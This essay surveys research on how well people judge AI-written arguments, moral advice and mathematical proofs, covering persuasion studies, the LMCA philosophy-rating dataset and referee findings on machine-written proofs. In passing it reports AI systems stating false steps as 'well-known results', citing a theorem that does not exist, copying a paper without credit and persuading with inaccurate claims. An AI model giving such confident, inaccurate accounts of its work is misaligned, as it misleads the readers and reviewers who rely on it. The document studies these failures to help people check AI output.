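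In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers and colleagues (2025) asked people how likely a model's answers to multiple-choice and short-answer questions were to be correct. People who read the model's usual explanations overestimated its accuracy. Longer explanations made them more confident, even when the extra length didn't make the answers more accurate. But when the researchers changed the explanations to express the model's own uncertainty, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Confident wording can therefore be a useful cue if the model sounds less sure when it is more likely to be wrong.

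*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, the 2026 follow-up by Hackenburg's group, compared language models with competitive debaters and professional fundraisers. The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics, had about eight paid hours to research them and could earn bonuses for changing people's minds. In text conversations, the debaters shifted opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the models shifted opinions by 4.6 points more. In a separate test with a real charity, the fundraisers increased the average donation out of a £1 bonus by about 7 pence, and a model increased it by about 21 pence.

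The models' replies were 294 words long, compared with 54 for the debaters', and arrived almost instantly. Coaching the debaters with transcripts and examples of what the AI would have written didn't significantly improve their results. Limiting the models to short, slow replies brought them down to the coached debaters' level and cut the number of checkable claims in a conversation from about 37 to about 12. Under these limits, people rated the models' arguments about 12 points weaker on a 100-point scale, but their ratings of how well the model understood them and how much they enjoyed the conversation fell only about half as much.

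It can be reasonable to judge a case stronger when it contains more arguments, because several independent reasons can be better than one. But readers would need to give less weight to the false claims, and they seem not to have done so, since accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost unrelated to whether people felt that the persuader had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05, where 1 would be a perfect match). People who had received more inaccurate claims felt that they had learned a lot, just as they did with accurate ones.

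A confident tone doesn't explain the models' success. The models used fewer emphatic words than the human persuaders but also hedged less, and adjusting for these differences didn't reduce their advantage. Most of the persuasive effect later wore off. Among people who took a follow-up survey five to ten months later, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was no longer detectable.

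Machine-written arguments can impress careful judges as well as persuade people. In *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs* (de Wynter and Yuan, 2025), five professional annotators scored arguments from debates between GPT-4-era models and people who weren't trained debaters. The annotators didn't know that some of the debaters were machines. They judged 51 per cent of the models' arguments to be particularly good, compared with 31 per cent of the humans', but named the two sides as winners about equally often. The study had no independent measure of quality, so the models' arguments may really have been better. It was also small, with only 38 debates between a person and a model.

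### How often readers pick the better argument

To measure readers' accuracy, researchers need another way to know how good the arguments are. Marcoci, Webb and colleagues (2023), in *Validating a forced-choice method for eliciting quality-of-reasoning judgments*, used problems with known answers. Teams of volunteers had 48 hours to solve a set of problems in logic, probability, reading comprehension and other subjects, and to justify their answers. They wrote 279 justifications, averaging 162 words. Raters then saw a problem with two justifications and had to choose the better one. The researchers counted a choice as accurate if the team that wrote the chosen justification had also given the more accurate answer.

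The 218 novices, recruited online, chose accurately 62.2 per cent of the time. Six experts with postgraduate training in logic or the psychology of reasoning did so 74.4 per cent of the time. Guessing would give 50 per cent. The comparison is slightly unfair because the experts judged only nine of the 17 problems. On those nine, using a somewhat different scoring method, the novices scored 66 per cent and the experts scored 76 per cent.

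A percentage like this is hard to compare with results from other kinds of test, because choosing between two texts is easier than judging one by itself. Psychologists therefore use a measure called sensitivity, or d′ ("d-prime"). This measure assumes that each text gives the reader an impression of its quality, which chance makes a little too good or too bad. Impressions of the better texts form one bell curve, and impressions of the worse texts form another of the same width, centred lower. d′ is the distance between the two centres, measured in standard deviations. A reader who can't tell the better texts from the worse ones has a d′ of 0.

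A reader with two texts picks the one that makes the better impression. The difference between the two impressions is d′ on average, with a standard deviation of √2 because chance affects both of them. This gives:

> P(correct choice) = Φ(d′ ÷ √2)  
> d′ = √2 × z(P)

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x, and z is its inverse. For the novices, z(0.622) is about 0.31, so d′ is about 0.44. For the experts, z(0.744) is about 0.66, so d′ is about 0.93. That is less than half the d′ of 2 that a reader would need to choose correctly 92 per cent of the time, so even the experts' impressions of good and bad texts overlapped a lot.

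We can use d′ to estimate how often the same people would be right if they saw only one text, as someone reading a chatbot's answer usually does. If half of the texts are good and the reader doesn't lean towards approving or rejecting, the chance of a correct verdict is Φ(d′ ÷ 2), which is about 59 per cent for the novices and 68 per cent for the experts. Nobody measured these figures, and they depend on the bell-curve assumption, but they show how much easier the task is when readers can compare texts.

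Accuracy also varied widely between problems. Novices scored 98 per cent on a puzzle about patterns but only 36 per cent on one of the critical reasoning problems. Both groups did badly on a probability problem that almost every team got wrong. In that problem, group A and group B each have 100 people, and 20 per cent of group A and 60 per cent of group B have a flying licence. The problem asks how likely it is that a randomly chosen person without a licence belongs to group A.

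One problem asked for the probability that a person without a licence belongs to group A. One team counted 80 people without a licence in group A and 40 in group B, so its answer was 80 ÷ 120, or about 67 per cent, which is correct. Another team defined its symbols, cited Bayes' theorem and calculated 25 per cent. Its arithmetic was right, but it gave the probability for someone who does have a licence. This second justification was longer and looked more expert, but a reader could reject it without knowing the theorem, because group A has more people without licences and the answer therefore has to be above 50 per cent. On this problem, novices chose the more accurate answer 52 per cent of the time and experts only 44 per cent. Marcoci and colleagues suggest that there were too few good answers to choose from.

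Length was a useful cue in this collection. Among the 148 justifications that both groups judged, word count had a correlation of 0.27 with accuracy, compared with 0.34 for novices' choices and 0.41 for experts' choices. Someone who always preferred the longer text would have ranked the answers only a little less accurately than the novices did. This worked because people wrote the texts, and teams that got further with a problem probably had more to write about it. Length may be less useful for judging a chatbot's text, because a chatbot can write 300 words about anything.

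The volunteers wrote their justifications in early 2019, before chatbots of this kind existed, and had not been trained on what raters approve of. Novices who relied on length or neatness may have been using cues that worked for these texts but would fail for machine-written ones, so the figures of 62 and 74 per cent could be too high for chatbot text. The figures could also be too low for patient readers, because the novices made half their choices in less than about nine seconds, although they had often read the texts before.

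The scoring also treats the accuracy of the answer as a stand-in for the quality of the reasoning. A rater who prefers a well-argued wrong answer to a lucky guess has followed the instructions but gets marked wrong. Raters can also get full marks by solving the problem themselves and picking whichever team agrees with them, without judging its reasoning. Readers can't do this for a disputed question in ethics, where they can't look up the answer. The researchers also left out pairs with equally accurate answers, so the scores don't measure how well people can compare two arguments for the same conclusion.

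Raters didn't have to say what was wrong with the text they rejected. Someone can prefer the right text because of its layout, or distrust a bad argument without being able to find the faulty step. Reporting a specific mistake in a long proof, as a referee has to, is much harder than choosing between two paragraphs.

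## Rating machine-written philosophical arguments

Marcoci and colleagues could score their raters because every problem had a known answer. But nobody can look up whether people have free will, or whether utilitarianism (roughly, the view that we should do whatever produces the most well-being) is the right theory of ethics. So nobody can count how often a reader or a language model gets philosophical questions right.

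Cooper and colleagues, who published the ratings of the Aunt Dahlia critiques, call such questions conceptual. They mean questions with no accessible answer and no agreed method for finding one, but on which people can still make progress by debating arguments. Whether a chemical causes cancer isn't a conceptual question, because experiments can settle it. Many questions are only partly conceptual. For example, whether any voting rule can meet a given list of requirements is a mathematical question, but which requirements a voting rule ought to meet is a conceptual one.

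### Judging arguments instead of conclusions

Cooper and colleagues propose rating philosophical arguments without deciding which answers are right. They argue that people can judge arguments more reliably than conclusions, particularly when they see an argument alongside the claims it responds to.

In their example, Alice proposes utilitarianism and Bob considers two objections. One is that consequences aren't all that matters. Many people would divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, but wouldn't push someone in front of it to save the five. The other is that utilitarianism has a problem if the universe contains infinite well-being, because adding a little more wouldn't increase the total.

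A reader with no opinion about utilitarianism can still say a lot about these objections. Both are sensible if Alice hasn't addressed them. The trolley objection is more central to her theory, but it always depends on people's intuitions, and just describing the case adds little if she has already explained why she accepts some counterintuitive results. The infinity objection is harder to argue with, but it becomes nearly irrelevant if she has said that she is only discussing finite cases.

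Cooper and colleagues support the thesis by pointing out that philosophers have settled few of their big debates, but that both sides often agree on which arguments are important. This evidence is suggestive, but two philosophers can agree that an argument is important and still disagree about whether it works.

Raters also sometimes can't judge an argument without judging its conclusion. If a position depends on God's existence and a critic simply denies that God exists, the rater has to take a view on whether God exists. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge this, but say that it caused much less disagreement among their raters than differences of interpretation did.

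### What the raters scored

Their dataset, LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation), consists of position texts, critiques of them and expert ratings of the critiques. The positions come from books, blogs, students' philosophy coursework and other sources. The September 2025 paper describes 951 critiques, 478 of them written by language models, with 1,458 ratings. The version released in August 2026 has 1,461 critiques and 2,140 ratings. The results below on agreement between raters are from the 2025 version.

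Raters give each critique a score from 0 to 1 on seven dimensions:

| Dimension | What the rater asks |
|---|---|
| Centrality | How badly would the position suffer if the claims under attack were false? |
| Strength | How far does the critique refute those claims? |
| Correctness | How much of what the critique says is true? |
| Clarity | Can a careful reader pin down what it means? |
| Dead weight | How much of it contributes nothing to the argument? |
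| Single issue | Does it stick to one point? |
| Overall | How good is it, all things considered? |

In the rubric's example of centrality, a position claims that X and Y each have an independent 50 per cent chance of being true, and that either would make Z true. Z then has a 75 per cent chance of being true. Without X, that chance falls by a third, to 50 per cent, so a critique that attacks only X has a centrality of about 1/3. If the critique refutes X completely, its strength is 1. Multiplying centrality by strength gives the share of the position that the critique refutes, again 1/3. The rater starts from this product and adjusts it for insight, clarity and errors to reach the overall score.

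Several rules cover ways a critique can look better than it is. "Most philosophers think dualism is false" gets no credit for strength, because it appeals to authority without giving a reason. A complaint that a position ignores "nuanced complexities" counts as dead weight unless the critic explains which complexities and why they matter. A critique that says only that a policy could have downsides scores zero for strength, since anyone who proposed the policy would already know that. If a position is ambiguous, the rater gives extra weight to the plausible reading on which the critique does worst, so a critic gains little by attacking an implausible one.

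Other rules preserve credit for a good argument that appears among bad ones. If a critique makes one correct argument and nine wrong ones, its centrality multiplied by its strength should generally be the same as if it made only the correct argument, although its correctness score will be much lower. Readers can apply all these rules without giving scores.

Rating the critiques doesn't settle whether the position is true. Suppose two critiques would each halve the support for it. If they make independent points, a quarter of the support is left, but if the second only rewords the first, half is left. The author may also have good replies to both. Cooper and colleagues think that evaluating arguments helps people reach conclusions, but their main support for this is that people typically do reach philosophical conclusions by considering arguments.

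### Four ratings of one critique

Under approval voting, people can vote for as many candidates as they like. One position in the dataset is that it should be used because it is simple, reduces vote splitting and lets people vote honestly rather than strategically.

The critique attacks the last of these claims. Suppose Alice likes candidates A and B almost equally and hates C. In one sense, her most honest vote is for both A and B. But if she is confident that C will lose and worries that B might beat A, she should vote only for A. So approval voting makes her think strategically after all. Four people rated this critique:

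| Rater | Centrality | Strength | Centrality × strength | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emery Cooper | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| Lukas Finnveden | 0.34 | 0.94 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Chi Nguyen | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| Caspar Oesterheld | 0.33 | 0.63 | 0.21 | 0.29 |

The strength scores are far apart, but the overall scores are close. One reason is that it is often unclear which claim a critique attacks. This one could be attacking only the claim that approval voters never need to think strategically, in which case it almost completely refutes a small part of the position. It could also be attacking the broader claim that approval voting is expressive, which matters more to the position but is less damaged by the critique. Cooper and colleagues found this ambiguity so common that they compare raters only on the product of importance and strength.

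All four raters gave the critique nearly full marks for correctness and clarity, but none gave it more than 0.35 overall. The critique doesn't address the claims about simplicity and vote splitting. A reader who considered only whether the objection was right would have accepted it, and might have rejected approval voting too quickly.

### How far the raters agreed

To test agreement, four people independently rated the same 52 critiques, and two others rated some of them. They then spent seven to eight hours in meetings discussing their disagreements, and revised their ratings. Cooper and colleagues measured the distance between two ratings like this:

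> Distance = 0.5 × gap in overall score  
> + 0.2 × gap in centrality × strength  
> + 0.1 × gap in correctness + 0.1 × gap in clarity  
> + 0.05 × gap in dead weight + 0.05 × gap in single issue

If the human rater found the critique too unclear, only the clarity and overall scores count. For example, Claude Opus 4 misjudged the critique of premise 1 in the Aunt Dahlia argument. Its scores differed from Emery Cooper's by 0.9 overall, 0.9 on the product and 1.0 on correctness, for a distance of 0.73.

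These were the average distances from the raters' final average:

| | Distance from the final average |
|---|---|
| Human raters before discussion | 0.081 to 0.127 |
| Human raters after discussion | 0.058 to 0.069 |
| GPT-5 | 0.169 |

The comparison slightly favors the human raters, because the average included their own ratings but not GPT-5's. People who talk for hours may also converge just to be agreeable, although the raters were told to change a rating only for reasons related to the critique itself. The ratings from before the discussion are therefore better evidence, and they also show considerable agreement.

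Some of the early disagreement came from oversights. Emery Cooper rechecked most of her own ratings before she saw other people's, which reduced her distance from the final average from 0.123 to 0.077. She could also see ratings by language models, but these seemed to help much less than rereading the critiques, which a reader working alone can also do.

Discussion narrowed nearly all the large disagreements to a gap of at most 0.3 between any two raters, which is still quite wide on a scale from 0 to 1, but three stayed larger. One of these was over a critique of the position that poverty doesn't reduce people's freedom, only their ability to use it, because only interference by others can make someone unfree. The critic imagines one person born without legs and another whose government removes their legs at birth, and argues that it seems odd to call the first free to walk and the second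 unfree. The four raters gave the critique overall scores of 0.35, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.78, and differed over how compelling they found the comparison.

In another case, the position was that the state should mix ethnic groups across residential districts, relocating households if necessary. The critique was that people have a right to choose where they live. Overall scores ranged from 0.13 to 0.70. The raters disagreed about how far someone who proposes forced relocation must already have considered this objection.

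The most direct support for the thesis is that raters largely agreed about the strength of one critique even though they held opposite views on whether its conclusion was correct. The test shows that a small group can judge arguments fairly similarly. But it didn't measure how closely the same people agreed about philosophical conclusions in general, so it can't show how much harder it would have been to agree on the answers. Several of the raters work together, and Cooper and colleagues accept that other raters might have produced different results.

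### One main rater and recognisable prose

Emery Cooper rated 946 of the 951 critiques in the 2025 version and 1,445 of the 1,461 in the 2026 version, so for many critiques the "human rating" is one person's opinion. She rated carefully, taking about 5 to 15 minutes even for short texts. Her ratings also don't seem eccentric. On the 209 critiques that both she and Oesterheld had rated by 2025, his ratings differed from her first ones by an average of 0.139, compared with 0.208 for GPT-5.

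Except in some early ratings, the raters weren't shown who or what had written a critique, but they could often tell when it was a language model. The model-written critiques in the dataset are disproportionately weak, while the long ones the researchers wrote are almost always strong, so a machine judge could do well just by recognising the researchers' style. Human raters who recognised a language model's style might also have looked harder for mistakes, and the published results can't rule this out.

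The weak model-written critiques don't show that models are worse philosophers than people, because they aren't a fair sample. The researchers generated a large number and, to make the dataset difficult, kept many that their best machine judges disagreed about. They also picked some that the judges had rated highly, sometimes wrongly.

### How well language models judge

In the 2025 paper, Cooper and colleagues tested whether models could tell which of two critiques of the same position was better. A model that ranked a pair incorrectly got a penalty equal to the gap between Emery Cooper's scores for the two critiques. For example, if she had scored them 0.45 and 0.43, the penalty was 0.02. GPT-5 had an average penalty of 0.080, compared with 0.173 for random guessing.

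A guesser gets half the pairs wrong, so a judge who got every pair wrong would have twice a guesser's penalty, or about 0.346. GPT-5's penalty is about 23 per cent of that, which means it made roughly half as many mistakes as a guesser, with mistakes about large differences counted more heavily. Two of the weakest models did no better than guessing.

Letting models reason for longer before answering made little difference and sometimes made their judgements worse. Cooper and colleagues suspect that companies train this kind of reasoning mainly on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, and that the skill doesn't carry over to philosophy. If so, the lack of checkable answers in philosophy is a problem for training models as well as for testing them.

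*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports newer results. The index combines three tests and runs from 0, for random guessing, to 100. On 10 August 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had the highest score, 73.6, with a margin of error of 2.1 points. Most of the researchers work at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, but they developed the index with Anthropic.

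LMCA counts for 60 per cent of the index, and the other two tests count for 20 per cent each. The researchers don't expect any model to reach 100. Because human ratings are noisy, they estimate that even an ideal judge would score about 85 on LMCA, which gives a ceiling of about 91 for the whole index:

> 0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91

Scores have risen steadily since late 2024, and the researchers loosely expect models to start approaching the LMCA ceiling around August 2027.

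The LMCA score in the index isn't comparable with the penalties in the 2025 paper. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, the score is the correlation between a model's overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100. Correlation ignores general leniency, so a model that rated every critique 0.3 higher than the experts did would get a perfect score. A model with a high score is therefore good at sorting better critiques from worse ones, but it might still give 0.8 to a critique that an expert would give 0.5.

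A more basic limitation is that LMCA counts disagreement with the experts as error, so a model that found a flaw they had all missed would lose marks. This matters little while models make mistakes as plain as the one about Aunt Dahlia, but it means LMCA can't show whether a model judges philosophy better than the experts do.

### Testing consistency and decision theory

The other two tests in the index don't depend on anyone's opinion of an argument. ACCoRD measures whether a model's answers are logically consistent. Suppose a model says there is a 30 per cent chance that fish feel pain, and in a separate conversation gives a 40 per cent chance both that fish feel pain and that fishing is wrong. At least one of these numbers must be wrong, because two claims can't be more likely together than either is alone. A reader can spot this without knowing whether fish feel pain. The full dataset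 has nearly 14,000 such constraints, all written by models, but the index uses only the 567 that the researchers checked themselves.

Consistency is a fairly weak test of reasoning. Someone who believes that the Earth is flat and that every photograph of a round Earth is fake may be perfectly consistent. But if a model contradicts itself on a subject, that is a good reason not to trust its reasoning there.

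DTBench covers decision theory, the study of how to make rational choices, and focuses on puzzles like Newcomb's problem. In this thought experiment, a player can take either a closed box or both the closed box and an open one containing $1,000. A predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box if it expected the player to take only that box, or left it empty if it expected the player to take both.

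Some questions about Newcomb's problem have correct answers. If the predictor is right 90 per cent of the time whatever the player does, people who take only the closed box get an average of $900,000, and people who take both get an average of $101,000. But philosophers disagree about whether a rational player should take both. Some say no because people who take one box end up richer. Others say yes because the contents of the boxes are already fixed, so taking both always gives $1,000 more.

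Epoch AI notes that DTBench has 407 questions with objectively correct answers and 130 unscored questions about attitudes, such as whether to take one box. Random guessing would get 40 per cent of the scored questions right. Claude Fable 5, another Anthropic model, got 98 per cent, so models can now answer almost all the questions in these puzzles that have an agreed answer. The score doesn't measure their judgement on questions that philosophers dispute.

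### Comparisons with human philosophers

The index measures how well models judge arguments, not how well they write them. Other researchers have compared machine-written philosophy with human writing directly, but mostly by asking readers to guess who wrote a text or say how much they liked it.

Eric Schwitzgebel, David Schwitzgebel and Anna Strasser tried the first approach in *Creating a large language model of a philosopher* (2023). They trained GPT-3, a model from 2020, on the works of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. They asked Dennett and the model the same ten philosophical questions, and collected four answers to each from the model without picking the best. Readers had to find Dennett's answer among the five, so guessing would succeed 20 per cent of the time.

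Experts on Dennett's work did better than chance but substantially worse than the researchers expected. The 302 readers of philosophy blogs did about as well as the experts, while the 98 ordinary participants scored close to chance. On two questions, experts chose at least one of the machine answers more often than Dennett's own.

This test measures resemblance to Dennett. A machine answer could pass by combining his vocabulary with one of his familiar opinions, even if its reasoning made no sense, and an excellent argument could fail because Dennett would never have used it. Still, the result shows that experts can't rely on style and general outlook to identify the author of a philosophical text, and this was already true with a model that is now very old.

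Aharoni and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, had people compare explanations of why certain actions are or aren't wrong, half written by university students and half by GPT-4. Participants rated GPT-4's explanations as better, but they could also tell which ones it had written. Aharoni and colleagues suggest that participants may have recognized GPT-4's explanations by their sophistication. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes the apparent superiority to style.

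*AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o's advice with that of the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, a harder benchmark than students. Appiah answers readers' dilemmas in the *New York Times* column "The Ethicist". According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 participants rated advice on 50 dilemmas and considered GPT-4o's more morally correct, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate than Appiah's. Only the ratings for nuance did not differ significantly.

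As the word "perceived" in the paper's title indicates, a high rating for thoughtfulness shows only that the advice seemed thoughtful to people recruited online. Those raters did not have to reconstruct an argument or identify a false premise. The critique of premise 1 in the Aunt Dahlia argument got full marks for clarity and almost none for strength, but a reader asked only how thoughtful it was might have rated it highly.

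Participants may also have rewarded advice they already agreed with. In an earlier part of the study, evaluators agreed with a GPT model's moral judgements more often than with those of ordinary people. If people rate a justification more highly because they like its verdict, as research on belief bias would predict, some of the model's advantage came from its conclusions rather than its reasoning. Scientific American quotes the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who urged caution about such tests given how difficult the column's dilemmas are.

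Better-qualified judges don't solve the problem if they answer the same kind of question. In an earlier study, *Can AI Provide Ethical Advice?*, Terwiesch and Meincke (2023) compared GPT-4's advice with Appiah's column using three groups of judges, including business students at Wharton. But they asked the judges how useful the advice seemed, and useful advice can rest on a bad argument.

A fair comparison of human and machine reasoning would need texts by both on the same questions, edited to a similar style and length, with experts scoring the arguments on something like the LMCA rubric. Philosophers including David Chalmers and Hilary Greaves are judging longer machine-written work for the first AI Philosophy Competition. Entrants could submit up to three original essays on any philosophical topic, each written mainly by AI, with a report on how they produced it. Entries closed on 31 October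 2026, and the organisers plan to announce the results at the end of January 2027. The competition has no human-written essays for comparison. Entrants could also guide the AI and choose which essays to submit, so the winners may be much better than what a chatbot usually writes.

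## Checking machine-written proofs and scientific papers

A complete mathematical proof contains everything a reader needs to judge it. Someone who knows the subject can check each step, and if every step holds, the theorem is true. A paper about an experiment reports events, such as 200 patients taking a drug or a program labelling 93 per cent of images correctly, and readers cannot confirm from the text alone that these events happened.

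Real proofs fall a little short of this ideal. Most rely on theorems from other papers, which the reader has to look up or take on trust. A proof with no mistakes can also prove something other than what was asked.

### What referees found in 39 proofs

In the First Proof project, mathematicians test AI systems on research problems they have solved but not yet published. The organisers didn't grade the answers to their first ten problems. *First Proof* (2026) explains that judging answers to research-level questions still takes a human expert.

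For the second round, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, recruited 30 of them. Four AI systems produced 39 solutions to ten new problems, and two or three referees read each solution without knowing which system had written it. The editors then gave each solution one of four grades:

| Grade | Meaning | Solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Essentially flawless | Any complaints are about style | 5 |
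| Minor revisions | A few errors that are easy to correct | 12 |
| Major revisions | A flaw that would take significant work to fix | 3 |
| Reject | The strategy can't clearly be saved | 19 |

Referees separated minor from major revisions by asking whether they would trust a mathematician in the field to fix the error without anyone checking the fix. A correct and comprehensible solution couldn't be graded below minor revisions, however bad its writing or citations were.

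Of the 39 solutions, 17 passed, and seven of the ten problems were solved by at least one system. These results don't give a general error rate for machine-written proofs, because the organisers had picked problems that leading models couldn't solve in half an hour, and one of the four systems had technical faults and passed only once. The results also can't be compared with human performance, because the mathematicians' own solutions had already been refereed and corrected.

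The referees' comments are more useful to a reader than the totals. The referees often noticed that a system had worked out the routine parts in detail and hurried over the hardest step. One solution spelled out that (d − 1) − b equals d − b − 1. Another was clear on the easy material, but its crucial step was only a vague paragraph that appealed to standard arguments and cited important books and papers that didn't bear on the claim. A reader with limited time should look first for the place where the argument becomes less detailed.

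Some of the fatal flaws were much easier to catch than others:

| Fatal flaw | What a reader needed to catch it |
|---|---|
| The model wrote that its own solution was incomplete (at least five solutions) | The text |
| The proof establishes a different, weaker theorem | The text and the original question |
| An inequality can't hold at every scale | The text and a short calculation |
| The key theorem isn't in the paper cited for it | The cited paper |
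| A result about almost every case is used for every case | The cited result and some expertise |
| The hardest step is called standard but isn't | Expertise |

The scaling error came from a problem about shapes in four-dimensional space. One referee noticed that multiplying every length by c multiplies the left sides of two inequalities by c⁴ and the right sides by c⁵. Whichever side is supposed to be larger, each inequality will fail if the shapes are made big enough or small enough. This check is close to checking the units of a formula, and a reader can do it without understanding the geometry. The inequalities in the problem itself pass it. For example, one compares R₁R₂R₃R₄ with S₁S₂^(1/2)S₃^(3/2)S₄, where all the letters are lengths and the exponents add up to four on both sides.

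Another system's supposed solution to the same problem relied on a theorem it attributed to an earlier paper by Larry Guth, the mathematician who had posed the problem. Guth's paper contains no such theorem. The quoted theorem was practically the statement to be proved, so the rest of the argument was short and valid. A reader couldn't discover the false citation by checking the inference, but might wonder why a research problem followed so easily from a published result.

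The confusion of "almost every" with "every" was harder to find. In a problem about a randomly changing system, the proof needed a property to hold at every point, which the model had described as the key point of the proof. But the model cited a result that guarantees the property only at almost every point, which allows exceptions with probability zero. Abouzaid and colleagues think a non-expert would have had trouble isolating the error. Another system wrote an essentially flawless proof for the same problem, using a different method from the human proof and obtaining a somewhat stronger intermediate result.

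### Small mistakes that make a problem easy

*IMProofBench* (Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues, 2025) contains 77 research-level problems collected from mathematicians. The mathematician who wrote each problem grades the models' solutions from 0 to 3, without knowing which model wrote them, and marks the kinds of error they contain. GPT-5.4 solved 49 per cent of the problems completely, Gemini 3.1 Pro 46 per cent and Claude Opus 4.6 32 per cent.

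Logical errors, such as unfounded assumptions and false implications, were the most common. Graders found them in 40 per cent of Claude Opus 4.6's responses, while invented results, miscalculations and conceptual errors each appeared in well under 20 per cent. Almost no model responses contained an admission of being stuck, even on open problems.

A failed proof typically contained just one false claim or extra assumption that made the problem much easier. The model would state it confidently, perhaps as a "well-known result". Different models sometimes made the same mistake independently, so a reader who compares two chatbots' proofs may find the same false step in both.

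One of the published examples asks for a formula for the number of certain labelled graphs in terms of a whole number g, called the genus. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly found the first three values, 2, 9 and 21 for g = 2, 3 and 4, then wrote that they implied a quadratic formula. Three values can never imply this, because any three points with different values of g lie on some quadratic or straight line. The quadratic through these three gives 38 for g = 5 and 119 for g = 8, but the true numbers are 34 and 114. A reader can see that the inference fails without knowing anything about these graphs, and one who can count the graphs for g = 5 can also show that the formula is wrong.

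A correct final answer is only moderate evidence of a good proof. On the 45 problems scored both ways, the correlation between a model's final-answer score and its proof grade was 0.51.

### A proof that assumed its conclusion

*The AI Research Assistant* (Bui-Thanh, 2026) describes using Claude and ChatGPT to prove theorems about numerical integration, which estimates the area under a curve from a few measurements. One of the models' mistakes is plausible, and understanding the simplest case requires only school calculus.

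Take a curve f(x) between x = 0 and x = 1, and write f′ for its slope. Integration by parts gives an exact formula for the area, whatever number we choose for c:

> ∫₀¹ f(x) dx = (1 + c) f(1) − c f(0) − ∫₀¹ (x + c) f′(x) dx

The first two terms estimate the area from the heights at the two ends, and the last integral corrects the estimate. If c is −½, both heights get a weight of ½. This is the trapezoidal rule, which multiplies the average of the two heights by the width.

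Bui-Thanh was working on a general version that also uses the curve's derivatives at both ends. He wanted to show that if the weights at one end match those of a standard rule, the weights at the other end do too. He suggested to the model that the weights at one end might mirror those at the other, and the model returned a proof that flipped the curve from left to right.

Bui-Thanh doesn't reproduce the proof, but the simple case shows how such an argument can go wrong. Flipping a curve doesn't change the area under it. If we choose c = 0, and then apply the same formula to the flipped curve, we get two expressions for one area:

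> ∫₀¹ f(x) dx = f(1) − ∫₀¹ x f′(x) dx  
> ∫₀¹ f(x) dx = f(0) + ∫₀¹ (1 − x) f′(x) dx

The first line gives all the weight to f(1) and the second gives it all to f(0). Both lines are true, which is possible because their correction terms also differ. Matching the lines term by term to conclude that f(0) and f(1) have equal weights is valid only if the correction terms match too, and that requires the symmetry the proof was supposed to establish.

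Bui-Thanh found that the model's proof assumed that the weights were symmetric. When he objected, the model offered another proof, which assumed that the polynomial in the correction term was symmetric, and that isn't true in general either. He then told it to use the standard rule, and it produced a clean, correct proof. In our simple case, the standard rule gives f(0) a weight of ½, so c must be −½ and f(1) also has a weight of ½. The weights are symmetric only under a condition that the faulty proofs left out.

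On another occasion, a model claimed that the symmetry holds even without the condition, and gave a believable proof using advanced methods. Bui-Thanh thought the claim was too good to be true, went through the proof and found a false step. The first of our two lines has weights 1 and 0, which is enough to refute the claim without reading the proof.

This is one researcher's experience and gives no error rate. He also credits the models with a construction he had failed to find and with long calculations that he and his students couldn't finish.

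### Correct proofs of the wrong theorem

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left behind more than a thousand problems, which Thomas Bloom lists on a website. In December 2025, a team led by Google DeepMind ran a research system based on Gemini on the 700 that were still marked as open. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, report what happened. The system's own checker passed 212 answers as potentially correct. Twelve were too ambiguous for people to grade, which left 200:

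| Human verdict | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Technically correct, but not for the intended question | 50 | 25% |
| Correct for the intended question | 13 | 6.5% |

Of the 63 technically correct answers, about four in five were to questions Erdős hadn't meant to ask. A reader who checked only the steps would have accepted all 63.

Most of the misreadings came from terms with more than one accepted meaning. "Convolution", for example, can mean different ways of combining two sequences of numbers. To find the sixth term, additive convolution uses pairs of positions that add up to 6, such as 2 and 4, while Dirichlet convolution uses pairs that multiply to 6, such as 2 and 3. A proof about one may not hold for the other. The website explains which meaning it uses, but nobody had given the system those conventions.

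In other cases the problem statement was wrong. The system correctly solved a non-trivial problem listed as Erdős-75, which the website had copied accurately from one of Erdős's papers. Outside experts then pointed out that Erdős had misstated the problem in that paper.

A proof also doesn't show whether its result is new. Eight of the 13 answers to the intended questions were to problems that already had published solutions. An offhand remark in a 1981 paper had settled one problem, apparently without its authors realising. The count of new solutions found without human help fell from nine to five as experts searched further. Feng and colleagues found this search harder than checking whether the proofs were correct, and warn that a model may reproduce an argument from its training data without anyone noticing.

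First Proof's referees also found that several solutions to one problem closely followed a recent paper by Richard Schwartz, who had set the problem. One solution copied parts of the paper line by line, including its labels, without citing it. The mathematics was correct and the solution passed, but the referees thought a journal would probably have rejected it immediately if a person had submitted it.

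Formal verification doesn't remove these difficulties. A program such as Lean can confirm that a proof establishes the statement someone typed in, but not that this is the statement people cared about. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) recounts how AI systems produced a Lean proof for a problem that was vaguely worded on the website. Erdős's intended meaning was unclear, so people had to settle what the question was. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) describes automated grading of First Proof's solutions, with a separate step to check that each proof addressed the assigned problem.

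OpenAI's 722 manuscripts of October 2026 need all of these checks. Software has confirmed the steps for the 42 per cent of results with a complete Lean proof, but people still have to compare the formal statements with the intended theorems and search for earlier proofs. For the other 58 per cent, people also have to check the steps.

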